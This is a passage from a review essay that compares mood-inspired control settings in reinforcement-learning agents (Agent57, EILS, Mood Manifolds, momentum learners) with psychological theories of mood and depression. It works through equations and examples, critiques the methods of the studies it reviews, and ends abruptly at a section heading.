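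When Feehan and Fatima put the model on a fixed grid, where agents always met the same neighbours, they found the same trends but smaller effects. Adding more moody agents increased mutual cooperation only because it brought cooperative agents into contact with each other. Feehan and Fatima also tried a later version of the mood formula, which lets a good mood fall more easily. This version changed the mood value much more effectively than the original seemed to, but the agents took far longer to settle into stable behaviour, if they settled at all.

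### Discontent as a reason to try something else

Game theory also uses mood as a label for the states of a simple learning rule. In *Improved Trial and Error Learning for Random Games*, Taupin, Leturc and Le Martret (2025) study agents that can see only their own actions and payoffs. Each agent is in one of four moods and remembers a benchmark, which consists of an action and the payoff the agent expects from it.

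A content agent repeats its benchmark action and only occasionally tries another. If its payoff drops without a change in its action, it becomes watchful and waits a round. If the payoff is still low, it becomes discontent and picks actions at random until it accepts one, and it is more likely to accept an action with a high payoff. An unexpected improvement makes a content agent hopeful, and if the improvement lasts another round, the agent adopts the higher payoff as its benchmark.

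For example, an agent that is used to a payoff of 0.6 becomes watchful when it gets 0.4. If the next payoff is 0.6, the agent becomes content again, but if it is still 0.4, the agent starts exploring.

Taupin and colleagues proved that this works if every group of agents can affect someone outside the group and the acceptance probabilities stay within certain bounds. If some combination of actions gives everyone the maximum payoff, the agents will eventually reach one and stay there. Otherwise, when experiments are rare enough, the agents spend nearly all their time in the best of the game's equilibria, where no agent could gain by changing its action alone. If the game has no equilibria, they favour combinations that balance high total payoffs against stability.

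As in Broekens's type A agent, disappointment leads to exploration. The proof depends only on the rules and would still hold if the moods were numbered one to four instead of named. But it does show that particular moods have particular functions. Taupin and colleagues also analyse a version without the hopeful and watchful states. This version still finds combinations with a high total payoff, but it no longer favours equilibria. Waiting a round in these states lets an agent distinguish another agent's brief experiment from a lasting change.

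These moods are very brief, because a hopeful or watchful agent usually decides what to do after one more round. For games with noisy payoffs, Taupin and colleagues slow the process down by having each agent repeat an action for a whole period, average the payoffs, and ignore small changes.

### Thirty-six moods and a frozen network

*Mood Manifolds*, a recent project by Fumarola and Ruan from Amazon Web Services, uses the word "mood" for three numbers that act on the whole agent. Fumarola and Ruan start from Doya's proposal that neuromodulators set learning parameters, and name the numbers after dopamine and serotonin. The dopamine gain multiplies every prediction error. One serotonin number weights an entropy bonus, and the other sets a penalty for being near danger. The agent plays Pac-Mind, a maze game with pellets to eat and four ghosts to avoid, and a second game based on MiniHack,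 with lava and spikes.

Fumarola and Ruan trained agents at 36 combinations of the three numbers. The results below come from that manuscript and from *Mood Swings*, their web summary of the same work.

| Gain, entropy weight, danger penalty | Pac-Mind return | Pac-Mind collisions | MiniHack return | MiniHack deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 (standard agent) | 134 | 2.1% | 94 | 4.1% |
| 4, 0, 0 (high dopamine) | 155 | 4.2% | 116 | 12.3% |
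| 1, 0.05, 1 (high serotonin) | 124 | 0.7% | 85 | 1.3% |
| 4, 0.05, 1 (mixed) | 142 | 1.8% | 105 | 4.9% |

Across all 36 combinations, those with higher returns also tended to have more collisions, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The danger penalty made the high-serotonin agents cautious. On its own, it cut collisions in Pac-Mind from 2.1% to 0.7%, while the entropy weight alone raised them slightly, to 2.5%. So the most mood-like effect here comes from changing the reward, and a designer could make any agent cautious in much the same way, by penalizing it for getting close to ghosts.

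The dopamine effect is hard to explain because the agents used the Adam optimiser. When the entropy weight is zero, multiplying every error by 4 multiplies all the gradients by 4, and Adam's rescaling should cancel most of the increase.

Fumarola and Ruan set these numbers before training, and nothing that happens to the agent changes them. They reset the network for each combination, so the table compares separately trained agents, not one agent as its mood changes.

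Yet Ruan, Fumarola and Torres, in *Knobs of the Mind*, presented the work at the 2025 ICML machine-learning conference mainly as a way to change an agent's mood without retraining, by training it once, locking every weight, and then steering it with the three numbers. The algorithm in *Mood Manifolds* can't do this, because the three numbers appear only in the formulas that update the weights, and the agent picks its actions from the observation and the weights alone. Once the weights are locked, changing the danger penalty from 1 to 1,000 doesn't change what the agent does.

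The manuscript includes a graph of a mid-episode switch from an impulsive to a cautious mood, but the graph is not evidence that the switch works. According to the caption, the curves are "illustrative" and "conceptually represent smoothed data". They show the agent's entropy and its distance from the nearest ghost both rising within tens of steps.

The conference slides, also titled *Knobs of the Mind* (Fumarola and Ruan, 2025), give a different rule for choosing actions. This rule uses the exploration number to set a temperature, so changing it would affect a frozen agent immediately. The other two numbers still matter only during training. The slides also describe an automatic search for the best constant values, which found a good combination in 230 episodes. This search would not make the agent's mood respond to how things are going.

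The slides compare the mood agent with an adaptive agent that uses a meta-gradient to adjust its settings and has no emotional name. The two had nearly the same average reward, 0.87 for the mood agent and 0.85 for the meta-gradient agent, but the meta-gradient agent was somewhat safer, with a collision rate of 1.8% compared with 2.5%. The mood agent ran about nine times faster, but its software was optimised for speed and the other agents' software was not.

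In another manuscript also called *Mood Manifolds*, Fumarola and Ruan prove that a number that appears only in the training formulas cannot steer a frozen agent whose policy does not depend on it. They built a new agent that receives the mood as an input. During training, each episode has a randomly chosen mood, made up of a weight on reward, a weight on danger and a temperature. The agent learns how to act in all of these moods, and its own weights can then be frozen.

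In this version, the agent starts in a reward-seeking mood, and an alarm goes off when its estimate of future danger gets unusually high. Over the next ten steps, the controller shifts the mood towards caution. In the new version of Pac-Mind, this cut the rate of collisions after an alarm from 6.1% to 1.7%. In the MiniHack game, deaths after an alarm fell from 8.4% to 2.3%, but the remaining reward also fell by about a tenth.

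Fumarola and Ruan also ran good comparisons this time. An agent trained with mood-dependent formulas but no mood input hardly responded to the switch. A library of 64 separately trained specialists did better, but still incurred nearly twice as much danger as the new agent after an alarm. The alarm finally gives the mood a cause in the agent's own situation, but a sudden response to a particular threat is more like fear than a mood.

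### Stress that raises the learning rate

In December 2025, Tiwari (2025), in *Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)*, proposed three signals that the agent computes from its own history. They adjust PPO, a popular algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. Stress, σ, is a running average of bad surprises, and it sets the learning rate, α:

σ ← 0.95 σ + 0.05 × max(0, −δ)

α = 0.0003 × (1 + 5 tanh σ)

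Here δ is the prediction error. Good surprises count as zero, so they don't cancel out bad ones. The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as stress grows, which caps the learning rate at six times its base value.

Suppose an agent with no stress gets a prediction error of −2 ten times in a row. After the first, stress is 0.1 and the learning rate is 0.00045. After the tenth, stress is 0.80 and the learning rate is 0.0013, more than four times the base rate. If the next 20 steps bring no bad surprises, stress decays to 0.29 and the learning rate falls to 0.00072.

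Stress therefore halves in about 14 steps once the shocks stop, which is quick for a mood. Stress also depends on surprise, so an agent that has come to expect failure can fail without stress. In a noisy world, an agent whose predictions are right on average will stay stressed, because good surprises don't offset the bad ones.

Curiosity, κ, is a running average of how badly the agent predicts what will happen next. It sets the weight on the entropy bonus:

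entropy weight = 0.1 × sigmoid(κ_set − κ)

The sigmoid function rises from 0 to 1. The weight is 0.088 when curiosity is 2 below its set point, κ_set, and 0.012 when it is 2 above, so the agent acts more randomly when it is bored. Tiwari describes the opposite in the results, with the weight falling once the agent has learned how a region works.

Confidence, φ, is 1/(1 + the variance of the last 50 value estimates). Higher confidence lowers the limit on how much each update can change the policy, to protect what the agent has learned. But φ depends only on how much the estimates vary, so an agent that consistently predicts poor outcomes can also have high confidence.

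In the abstract, Tiwari only hypothesises that EILS will beat standard methods, but the paper reports results averaged over five random seeds. In one test, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. After 500 episodes, gravity triples and the pole's mass doubles. EILS recovered in 45 episodes and PPO never did. Overall success rates were 76.5% for EILS and 18.6% for PPO. In a maze with a single reward, EILS succeeded 88.7% of the time, compared with 12.4% for PPO and 55.2% for PPO with a novelty bonus.

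PPO had a serious handicap in the pole test. Its learning rate followed a schedule and had fallen to 0.00001 by the time gravity changed. At that rate an agent can barely learn, so it will not adapt to new physics whether or not it has emotions. The EILS agent's learning rate rose to about 0.0018, 180 times as high.

A version of EILS with the stress effect switched off also failed to recover. By Tiwari's formula, its learning rate would have stayed at 0.0003, which suggests that this rate was too low. The result doesn't show whether a constant rate of 0.0018, or a simple rule that raises the rate whenever the score collapses, would have done as well as full EILS.

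The stress readings make the first possibility hard to dismiss. Stress reached 3.5 during the crisis and levelled off even higher, at about 4.0, after the agent had recovered. Both values put the learning rate practically at its maximum, so the agent learned at a nearly constant high rate from the change in gravity onwards.

### Disorders with the settings held fixed

The most careful experiments on an emotion-inspired agent use fixed settings. *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Prasad, July 2026) describes agents whose behaviour resembles seven psychological disorders. Each agent continually appraises its situation, for example by checking how many threats are in view, and these appraisals affect its value estimates. But Prasad sets the strength of each disorder in advance, and nothing that happens to the agent changes it.

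Six of the disorders come from changes to the reward. The "anxious" agent, for instance, gets a penalty whenever threats are in view, and the "depressed" agent gets one for every step forward. Only impulsivity comes from changing a control setting, by lowering the discount factor. In a corridor with a reward of 0.5 nearby and a reward of 1 farther away, agents should switch to the near reward when the discount factor falls below about 0.89. At the two lowest discount factors, they chose the near reward at least 94% of the time.

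Prasad then restored the normal discount and went on training the most impulsive agents. They never chose the far reward, because they had learned to go straight to the near one and no longer had the experiences that would have changed their estimates. A temporary change in a setting can thus have a lasting effect on behaviour, and an observer might well mistakenly conclude that these agents still had a short horizon.

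The discount also interacted with other changes. "Manic" agents, which are penalized when threats are out of view, died in lava in 70% to 82% of episodes. Lowering their discount as well cut the death rate to zero. Prasad attributes this to the several committed steps needed to reach the lava, which a short-sighted agent won't take.

Prasad also checked whether any penalty of the same size would have made the agents anxious. In one control, the agents received the same penalties in shuffled order, so they no longer coincided with threats. In another, random numbers replaced the appraisals. The original agents always avoided the risky route, but the control agents did so at most 20% of the time. The timing of the penalties therefore mattered, as well as their size.

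An experimenter could test EILS with a similar control by recording the stress signal from one run and using a shuffled copy to set the learning rate in another. The agent would then get the same learning rates, but at the wrong times. If it recovered from the change in gravity as quickly as with the unshuffled signal, it would have needed only a higher learning rate, not one that responded to its failures.

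## Is mood a setting of the learner or a running estimate of how things are going?

Broekens and Tiwari both built agents in which a record of how things have been going adjusts a control setting. In the main rival theory, mood is the record itself, a running estimate of whether life is turning out better or worse than expected. This estimate makes new rewards seem better or worse than they are, while the learning rate, horizon and exploration can all stay the same. Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues proposed this theory in *Mood as Representation of Momentum* (2016) to explain why people have moods.

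### Mood as a record of recent surprises

The theory builds on experiments about what makes people happy from moment to moment. Rutledge and colleagues had people choose repeatedly between a guaranteed payment and a gamble, and asked them after every two or three choices how happy they were. According to a review by Eldar and colleagues, happiness depended on whether people were doing better than expected, not on their total winnings. A smartphone version with 18,420 participants gave the same result. These ratings cover minutes, though, and a mood can last for days.

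*Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* reports experiments in which the size of a reward was unrelated to the odds that people were trying to learn. People's happiness followed surprises about the odds, not the amount they won. When the odds kept changing, people based their choices on fewer past trials, but their happiness still reflected about as many as before. This counts against the view that momentary mood simply is the learning rate.

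Eldar and colleagues add an effect of mood on learning. Their model has two updates:

mood ← mood + η [ (r − V(s)) − mood ]

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + f × mood − V(s) ]

The first equation keeps a running average of prediction errors, and η sets how quickly that average changes. The second is the usual update to a value estimate (without a next state), except that the agent adds a bonus to the reward in proportion to its mood, and f sets how large that bonus is for a given mood.

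Suppose an animal forages in an orchard where every tree has been giving 10 pieces of fruit. The weather improves and every tree now gives 14. Let α be 0.25, η be 0.5 and f be 1, with mood starting at 0. The first four visits go like this:

| Tree | Mood on arrival | Fruit found | Fruit as perceived | New expectation | Same, without mood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 14 | 14 | 11 | 11 |
| 2 | 2 | 14 | 16 | 11.5 | 11 |
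| 3 | 3 | 14 | 17 | 11.75 | 11 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 14 | 17.5 | 11.88 | 11 |

If these are the only four trees and the animal keeps going round them, its expectations after four rounds are between 13.8 and 14.0, compared with 12.7 for an animal without moods. By then its mood has dropped back to about 0.4, because little still surprises it.

The bias helps here because the trees changed together. If only the first tree had improved, the animal would still arrive at the second in a mood of 2, perceive its usual 10 pieces as 12, and raise its expectation to 10.5 even though that tree had not changed. Eldar and colleagues think rewards are probably linked in most cases, since success in gaining skills, resources, status and mates often goes together. The same bias also helps with a single source of reward if its changes tend to continue, for example when more fruit means spring is coming.

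In an experiment by Eldar and Niv, participants played slot machines, won or lost $7 on a wheel of fortune, and then played a different set of machines. Among participants who had described themselves as emotionally unstable, a win on the wheel lifted their mood, and the winners later preferred the machines they had played after it, even though the odds were similar. The losers in this group preferred the machines they had played before the wheel. The wheel also changed the response to rewards in the striatum, a brain area that receives dopamine signals.

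Faster learning could produce a preference for the later machines only if people had started out expecting too little, because it moves estimates towards the true odds sooner and the odds were similar in both games. A bias in how good the rewards seemed is a simpler explanation. But the effect appeared in the less stable participants, so it is weaker evidence about everyone else.

### Mood as integrated advantage

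Bennett, Davidson and Niv (2021), in *A Model of Mood as Integrated Advantage*, changed what the running average contains. In their theory mood tracks each action's advantage, A, over the agent's average action. One way to write such a leaky integral, a total from which older entries gradually drain away, is

mood ← mood + η (A − mood)

When an agent's value estimates are accurate, the prediction error after an action equals that action's advantage on average, so the two models often agree. They disagree when people learn what the option they didn't choose was worth. Suppose someone expects about 3 from either of two boxes, opens one and finds 5. The prediction error is +2. The other box turns out to hold 10. If the person was equally likely to open either, the average choice was worth 7.5 and the advantage of the actual choice was −2.5. A win can therefore lower mood in Bennett and colleagues'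 model. Bennett and colleagues use the model to explain several effects of this sort, including the effect of information about forgone alternatives.

They also use mood for a different purpose, to speed up the learning of a policy. Engineers often train neural networks with momentum, which moves each adjustable number partly in the direction of its recent updates, not just the latest one. Full momentum needs a separate running total for every adjustable number in the policy. Mood is a single number, so it can only approximate this. It makes the latest action seem better after a run of good choices and worse after a run of bad ones. The approximation works to the extent that recent experience has pushed the policy in similar directions.

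### Adding to a surprise and multiplying it

A learning rate multiplies a surprise, whereas a mood adds to it. At the second tree in the orchard, where mood is 2 and the learning rate α is 0.25, a good surprise of 4 raises the expectation by 1.5, but a bad surprise of 4 would lower it by only 0.5. An animal with no mood and a learning rate of 0.375 would also raise its expectation by 1.5 after the good surprise, but would lower it by 1.5 after the bad one.

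Mood as a learning rate and mood as a running estimate have completely different effects when a reward exactly matches the expectation. The error is then zero, so no learning rate will change the expectation. As a running estimate, a mood of 2 still raises the expectation by 0.5, and a mood of −2 lowers it by the same amount. Because the running estimate can be positive or negative, it also has something like valence.

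Over many outcomes, however, the two can be hard to tell apart. The standard momentum update is

u ← m u + g

w ← w + α u

Here g is the push that the latest outcome gives to a weight w, u is a fading total of recent pushes, and m is the fraction of that total that carries over to the next step. If every push is the same, the total grows from g to g + m g, then to g + m g + m² g, and approaches g/(1 − m). With m = 0.9 this limit is 10g, so the agent eventually moves as if its learning rate were ten times as high. The multiplier reaches 6.5 after ten steps and 9 after 22. If the pushes alternate between g and −g, the total settles at a size of g/(1 + m), which for m = 0.9 makes each step 53% as large as it would be without momentum.

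Sutton's rule gets a similar result by changing the learning rate itself. In the orchard model, the mood bonus has the same effect on a smaller scale. With the values above, a long run of equal surprises doubles each correction, while alternating surprises cut it by a third. So if an animal learns unusually fast when everything is improving, an observer can't tell from that alone whether it has a good mood or a high learning rate.

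A reversal would help distinguish momentum from a higher learning rate. Suppose steady pushes of g have built the total up to 10g, and the pushes then switch to −g. With m = 0.9, the weight keeps moving in the old direction for six more steps before it turns round. With no momentum and ten times the learning rate, it turns round immediately.

Eldar and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which found that rewards have less effect on the later choices of people in a depressed mood, and that lower valuation of the rewards explains this better than slower learning. This favours treating mood as a bias in how rewards are valued rather than as a learning rate. But the evidence comes from fitting models to choices, and a different reading of depression, discussed below, emphasises unequal learning rates.

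### A policy that extrapolates

Chelu and Precup (2025) built momentum into a learning agent and called it mood-like in *Mood as an Extrapolation Engine for Adaptive Learning & Decision-Making*. Most of the technical detail is in their earlier paper, *Functional Acceleration for Policy Mirror Descent* (2024), which presents the update as an optimisation method inspired by convex optimisation rather than psychology.

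Policy mirror descent improves a policy in rounds. In each round the agent estimates the value of every action, then shifts its policy towards the better ones, with a penalty for moving far from the previous policy. The momentum version replaces the latest estimate, Qₜ, with

Qₜ + c (Qₜ − Qₜ₋₁)

where c is the previous step size divided by the current one. If c is 1 and the estimated value of an action has just gone from 5 to 6, the agent updates its policy as though the action were worth 7. It assumes that the last change will happen again.

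The proof of faster convergence applies to idealised versions that look ahead to the next round instead of extrapolating from the last one. With suitable step sizes, a bound on the gap between the policy and the best possible one shrinks by a factor of γ² per round, compared with γ for the ordinary method. At γ = 0.9, cutting the main part of that bound to a hundredth of its size takes 22 rounds instead of 44. But looking ahead requires a second evaluation in every round and a model of the environment, so halving the number of rounds does not halve the work. The momentum version needs neither the second evaluation nor the model because it reuses the last change, and the 2024 paper's evidence for it is numerical.

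Chelu and Precup tested the method on sets of 50 randomly generated problems. Its lead over the ordinary method grew with fewer possible next states per action, a longer horizon and more actions. These are mostly problems in which a simple learner progresses slowly along a long, narrow route to the best policy. The lead also depended on how thoroughly the agent carried out each round's policy change, and it became negligible with only one small parameter update per round.

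They then added errors to the value estimates in problems with just two states. Momentum still helped when the errors were small, but with larger errors the agent overshot and began to oscillate. An agent that extrapolates from a mistaken estimate exaggerates the mistake. Policy iteration, which moves straight to the action that looks best with no penalty for a large change, also did worse as the errors grew. They left deep reinforcement learning for later work, so these results don't show that a mood would improve something like Agent57.

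The "mood" in this agent is also less general than the one in the orchard. Each action in each state has its own correction, which goes back only one round. An animal that used it would expect a tree that had just improved to keep improving, but it would not arrive at the next tree in a better mood. A good outcome in one state can raise the value estimates for other states, but this happens in an ordinary agent too.

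Mood can also oscillate in the psychological theory. Eldar and colleagues suggest that if mood strongly affects how good rewards seem and expectations adjust slowly, a good mood can strengthen itself. Rewards seem better than they are, which produces more good surprises and an even better mood. Eventually expectations catch up with the inflated rewards, mood returns to normal, and ordinary outcomes start to disappoint. The cycle then runs the other way. They propose this as a possible mechanism for bipolar disorder, in which mood could swing even though nothing in the person's surroundings has changed. The artificial agent's oscillation has a different cause, since it comes from errors in value estimates rather than from mood distorting rewards.

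### Finding out what a mood should add to reward

Chelu and Precup chose their mood-like term in advance, whereas Streicher and Dayan, in *Mood-Inspired Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation in Non-stationary Environments with Temporal Autocorrelation*, want to see what a learning algorithm produces on its own.

Streicher and Dayan's test problem resembles the orchard. An agent chooses among several options, and a hidden factor raises or lowers the general quality of each one. The factor drifts, so good times tend to follow good times. They work out the best behaviour for an agent that knows how the factor changes. They then use meta-gradients, the method Xu and colleagues used to tune the discount, to adjust how an agent without that knowledge learns.

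In the model from Eldar and colleagues, mood changes the reward that the agent perceives, so a meta-gradient can search for the subjective reward that makes the agent do best by an objective measure. If the search produced a bonus that followed the running average of recent surprises, that would be a good sign that the 2016 equations describe a useful adaptation and not just a quirk of human judgement. The experiment would test the two theories better if the agent could also adapt its learning rate, because it could then use either a setting or a bias to solve the same problem.

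The project is at an early stage. Streicher and Dayan had already used the method to optimise exploration in a bandit problem that does not change. For the version that changes, they describe baselines, which they plan to compare with existing models of mood.

### A setting that causes a low mood

Control settings could also matter to mood without being moods. Botvinick, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Depression as a disorder of distributional coding*, argue that depression comes from learning more from bad surprises than from good ones. The idea of separate learning rates in depression comes from Bennett and Niv:

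V(s) ← V(s) + α⁺ δ, if δ is positive

V(s) ← V(s) + α⁻ δ, if δ is negative

Suppose a reward is 0 or 10 with equal probability, and α⁻ is three times α⁺. The estimate settles around 2.5 instead of 5, because there a good surprise of 7.5 is balanced by a bad surprise of 2.5 that counts three times as much. *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* (2025) proves more generally that such a learner converges to a shifted average called an expectile.

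Botvinick and colleagues propose a biological reason for the imbalance. Recordings suggest that some dopamine cells respond more to good surprises and others more to bad ones, so together they learn a range of estimates from optimistic to pessimistic. In rodents, chronic mild stress silences many dopamine cells. If it mostly silences the optimistic ones, the remaining estimates will be too low on average. In a toy example with three estimates of 2.5, 5 and 7.5, losing the highest lowers the average from 5 to 3.75. The theory combines earlier findings and simulations, and Botvinick and colleagues say its most speculative claim is that stress mostly silences the optimistic cells.

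On this account, low mood directly reflects the pessimistic estimates. The learning rates cause the mood, but the mood can lag behind them. If α⁺ drops to 0.05 and α⁻ rises to 0.15 overnight, the average estimate in the example takes about seven outcomes to get halfway from 5 to 2.5. Mood would also take time to recover after the rates became equal again, because the person would first have to learn that things are better than they had come to expect.

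Eldar and colleagues also think unequal learning rates can cause depression, but with the inequality the other way round. In their account, a person who learns too little from bad surprises becomes too optimistic and is then constantly disappointed. Here are both cases for the same reward of 0 or 10:

| Learning rates | Expectation | Average surprise | Mood, if it follows surprise | Mood, if it follows expectation |
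|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5 | 0 | Neutral | Neutral |
| Three times higher for bad surprises | 2.5 | +2.5 | High | Low |
| Three times higher for good surprises | 7.5 | −2.5 | Low | High |

The disagreement is therefore about what quantity mood estimates. Eldar and colleagues suggest that a higher learning rate for bad surprises than for good ones may be normal, and may help to explain why most people are fairly cheerful and avoid risk. In Botvinick and colleagues' account, the same imbalance produces depression.

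The evidence is mixed. Many of the studies that Botvinick and colleagues review found that depressed people learn less from good outcomes, while their learning from bad ones is less affected or stronger. Depressed people also tend to be more averse to risk, which fits pessimistic estimates. However, Eldar and colleagues cite links between depression and risk-taking, and between low serotonin and impaired learning from bad outcomes.

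The happiness experiments support the 2025 theory less than they seem to. Botvinick and colleagues cite the model from Rutledge and colleagues because it includes expected value as well as surprise, so higher expectations add to happiness. But higher expectations also reduce surprise, which had the larger weight. Suppose happiness is the expectation plus twice the surprise. If the average reward is 5, someone who expects 2.5 has a happiness of 2.5 + 5 = 7.5, while someone who expects 5 has a happiness of only 5 + 0 = 5. The weights may be different for expectations that people have built up over years, since the experiment used short gambles, but the theory needs evidence that they are.

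Both accounts allow the learner to change before mood does. Eldar and colleagues cite evidence that drugs acting on serotonin change how depressed patients perceive emotional material before their mood obviously improves. *Mood-As-Momentum* (2026), a symposium programme from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a four-week mobile experiment in which stronger learning from reward and punishment predicted changes in everyday mood.

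## Do adaptive controllers do what moods do?

A control setting can resemble a mood in one way, such as changing slowly, and differ in every other, so a fair comparison needs a list of what moods do. Work in psychology and philosophy supports at least six items for that list, and each can serve as a test for an artificial agent.

### Six things that moods do

1. Moods follow good and bad fortune. Nettle and Bateson (2012), in *The Evolutionary Origins of Mood*, describe mood as building up from many separate experiences, so that repeated threats make an animal anxious and repeated rewards put it in a better mood. *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* models people's happiness from moment to moment as a sum of past rewards, expectations and surprises, with recent ones counting most. The model explained about two-thirds of the variation in happiness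 ratings in one laboratory and two online datasets, and just under half in a clinical one.
2. Moods outlast their causes. An animal that has met many threats stays on edge when none is present. The models in *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood* include a forgetting factor, which shrinks each event's influence by the same proportion on every trial. With a factor of 0.8, the influence halves in about three trials.
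3. Moods affect many processes, whatever those processes are about. Eldar and colleagues list effects on risk-taking, on attention to negative information and on how good rewards seem.
4. The effects of a mood form a pattern. People in a depressed mood enjoy things less, expect to fail and feel tired, and Nettle and Bateson interpret all three as reluctance to go after rewards. An anxious mood brings vigilance, poor sleep and attention to threats.
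5. Moods have valence. Nettle and Bateson leave felt pleasantness out of their definition, because nobody can observe what an animal feels. A test for agents has to do the same. It can instead check whether a good state makes the agent respond more to possible rewards and less to possible threats, and whether a bad state does the reverse.
6. Moods carry over to unrelated matters, where they can mislead. Nettle and Bateson treat this carry-over as a necessary condition for calling something a mood. The emotionally unstable people who won on a wheel of fortune, and then preferred the slot machines they played afterwards, are an example.

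Carry-over can be useful, even though it looks like a flaw. Suppose an animal loses 1 unit by fleeing and 100 by staying put when a predator is near. It should then flee whenever the chance of a predator is above 1%. A rustle in the grass multiplies the odds of a predator by ten. If a predator is normally nearby 1 time in 2,000, the chance after a rustle is only 0.5%, so the animal should stay. But if yesterday's attacks raise the estimate to 1 in 200, the chance after a rustle is 4.8%, and the animal should run.

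Nettle and Bateson contrast this with a "fixed-emotion architecture", in which an animal reacts to each event and then returns to the same thresholds. Such an animal doesn't use yesterday's events to predict today's. It also ignores its own condition, even though an animal that is lame today will probably be lame tomorrow and should keep avoiding risks. A mood that lasts but can change is most useful when today's conditions predict tomorrow's moderately well. If they predict nothing, the animal should forget them, and if conditions never change, it can keep the same thresholds for life.

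### Five systems compared

The table shows how five systems do on the tests. The meta-gradient agent is Xu and colleagues' agent, which tunes its own discount. The Schweighofer and Doya learner is the version without noise, in which the gap between recent and long-run reward sets exploration. The mood-labelled agents are Collenette and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma players, whose moods range from 0 to 100. The momentum learner is the animal in the orchard, whose mood makes rewards seem better or worse than they are.

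| Test | Meta-gradient agent | Agent57 | Schweighofer and Doya learner | Mood-labelled agents | Momentum learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows good and bad fortune | No | No | Yes, if reward changes | Yes | Yes, if rewards surprise it |
| Outlasts its cause | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Affects many processes | Yes | Yes, within one actor | Exploration only | Memory and exploration | Valuation only |
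| Has a coordinated pattern of effects | Only through the horizon | Yes, fixed by designers | Only through exploration | Yes, fixed by designers | Only through valuation |
| Has valence | No | No | In the signal, not the setting | Yes | Yes |
| Carries over to unrelated tasks | Untested | Untested | Untested | To new opponents | To other sources of reward |

In all five systems, the setting outlasts its cause, so this test barely distinguishes them. A stricter test would require the setting to last longer in environments where current conditions better predict future ones. In these versions of the five systems, a designer chooses how long past experience affects the setting. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, for example, tried windows of 160 to 640 episodes for Agent57's bandits before choosing one length for all the games.

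The mood-labelled agents do best overall because their designers wrote the features of mood into the rules. They are also among the simplest agents in the table, so it is unclear whether passing such tests is enough. The more capable agents, whose designers were not trying to imitate mood, do worse.

### Fortune and skill

Neither the meta-gradient agent nor Agent57 has settings that consistently track how well it is doing. Poor results can raise or lower the meta-gradient agent's discount γ, and raising every episode's score by the same amount has no lasting effect on which settings Agent57 chooses.

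Agent57 still fails this test, although people also get used to good fortune. Eldar and colleagues mention that happiness returns to its baseline even after a lottery win, but the winner is happier in the meantime. In Agent57, a general rise in reward could briefly make one actor more exploratory and another less so, and neither change would amount to a better mood.

The strongest reason to compare Agent57's controller to a mood is that its settings track the agent's skill. In *Gravitar*, the evaluator moved from exploratory, short-horizon pairs of settings to long-horizon pairs focused on the score, plausibly because looking far ahead helps only once the agent can play well enough to reach distant rewards. Skill changes slowly and affects what the agent should attempt, much as an animal's physical condition does in Nettle and Bateson's account. The bandit therefore serves a function that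 moods also serve. But it only learns which pair scores best, so no setting reflects that an agent is doing badly with every pair.

### Curiosity with a short horizon

Among the high-scoring agents, Agent57 comes closest to having a coordinated pattern, but its designers paired curiosity with a short horizon before training began. The fact that the two settings change together is therefore not evidence that the agent's experience coordinated them.

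The pattern was fixed in advance, but this is not a decisive objection, because natural selection presumably fixed much of the pattern in animals too. It would be more informative to know whether the pattern is useful enough for a controller to learn by itself. Engineers could test this by letting the bandit choose any combination of six novelty weights and six discounts. It would then have 36 options instead of the present 32, so the same algorithm should cope. The coupling would reflect something about the games if the bandit still paired high novelty weights with short horizons in most of them, and would be an artefact of the original options if it often paired high novelty weights with long horizons.

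A harder problem is that some controllers adjust exploration in the opposite direction from mood. According to Nettle and Bateson, repeated failure to get rewards makes an animal less ready to pursue them, and people in a good mood are more willing to try new ways of getting rewards. The Schweighofer and Doya learner instead explores more when rewards fall. Agent57 also tended to favour exploration early in several games, before it could play them well.

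Separating random choice from the active pursuit of novelty is one way to reconcile these findings. When the Schweighofer and Doya learner lowers its inverse temperature β, its value estimates influence its actions less. An observer could call this indifference just as well as curiosity, and indifference fits a low mood. This reading does not work for Agent57, whose novelty weight makes unfamiliar places attractive enough for it to plan a route to them. If Agent57's exploratory settings are a mood, they look like a good mood that tends to occur when scores are low.

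### Whose mood would it be?

Agent57's 256 actors can use different settings at the same time, so it is unclear what would have the mood. Each actor copies the shared network's weights every 400 frames, or about seven seconds of play, but has its own bandit with a record of recent scores, its own fixed rate of random actions and its own memory of the current episode. If one actor has a run of bad episodes, its bandit may switch to another pair of settings while the other 255 actors continue as before.

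A mood in this system would therefore have to belong to an actor. But all the learning takes place in the shared network, and an actor's "mood" would influence that network only by changing a small part of the experience it learns from. Averaging the settings over all the actors would give one number for the whole system, but no actor would respond to it.

MEME, the faster successor, avoids part of this problem because its central bandit's record of scores is a better candidate for a system-wide state than the actors' settings are. The meta-gradient agent does not have this problem because it uses a single γ throughout.

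### Why a discount has no valence

Nettle and Bateson place moods on two axes, one for how readily an animal responds to possible rewards and one for how readily it responds to possible threats. Pleasant moods combine a strong response to rewards with a weak response to threats, and unpleasant moods do the reverse.

Changing the discount moves an agent in a different direction on the chart, at right angles to the line from unpleasant to pleasant. A gain of 1 and a loss of 1, each ten steps away, count as +0.35 and −0.35 at γ = 0.9, and as +0.90 and −0.90 at γ = 0.99. Raising γ therefore makes the agent respond more to both distant rewards and distant threats, and lowering it weakens both responses.

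A short horizon can still look like a low mood. If the gain of 1 requires 0.5 of effort now, the agent will make that effort at γ = 0.99 but not at γ = 0.9. An observer who offered only rewards might call the short-sighted agent depressed. But that agent also won't make the same effort now to prevent the later loss. Nettle and Bateson allow for a mood that is depressed without being anxious, and a short horizon resembles it. But a change in γ alone cannot produce a state that is both depressed and anxious, or one that is eager for rewards and relaxed about threats.

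Temperature and the learning rate have the same limitation. Raising the temperature weakens both the preference for good options and the avoidance of bad ones, and raising the learning rate strengthens the effects of good and bad surprises alike. The momentum learner instead adds its mood to every outcome. A mood bonus of 0.5 makes a gain of 1 seem like 1.5 and a loss of 1 seem like a loss of 0.5, which is a shift towards positive valence. Using different learning rates for good and bad surprises could also produce valence.

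### Carry-over between games

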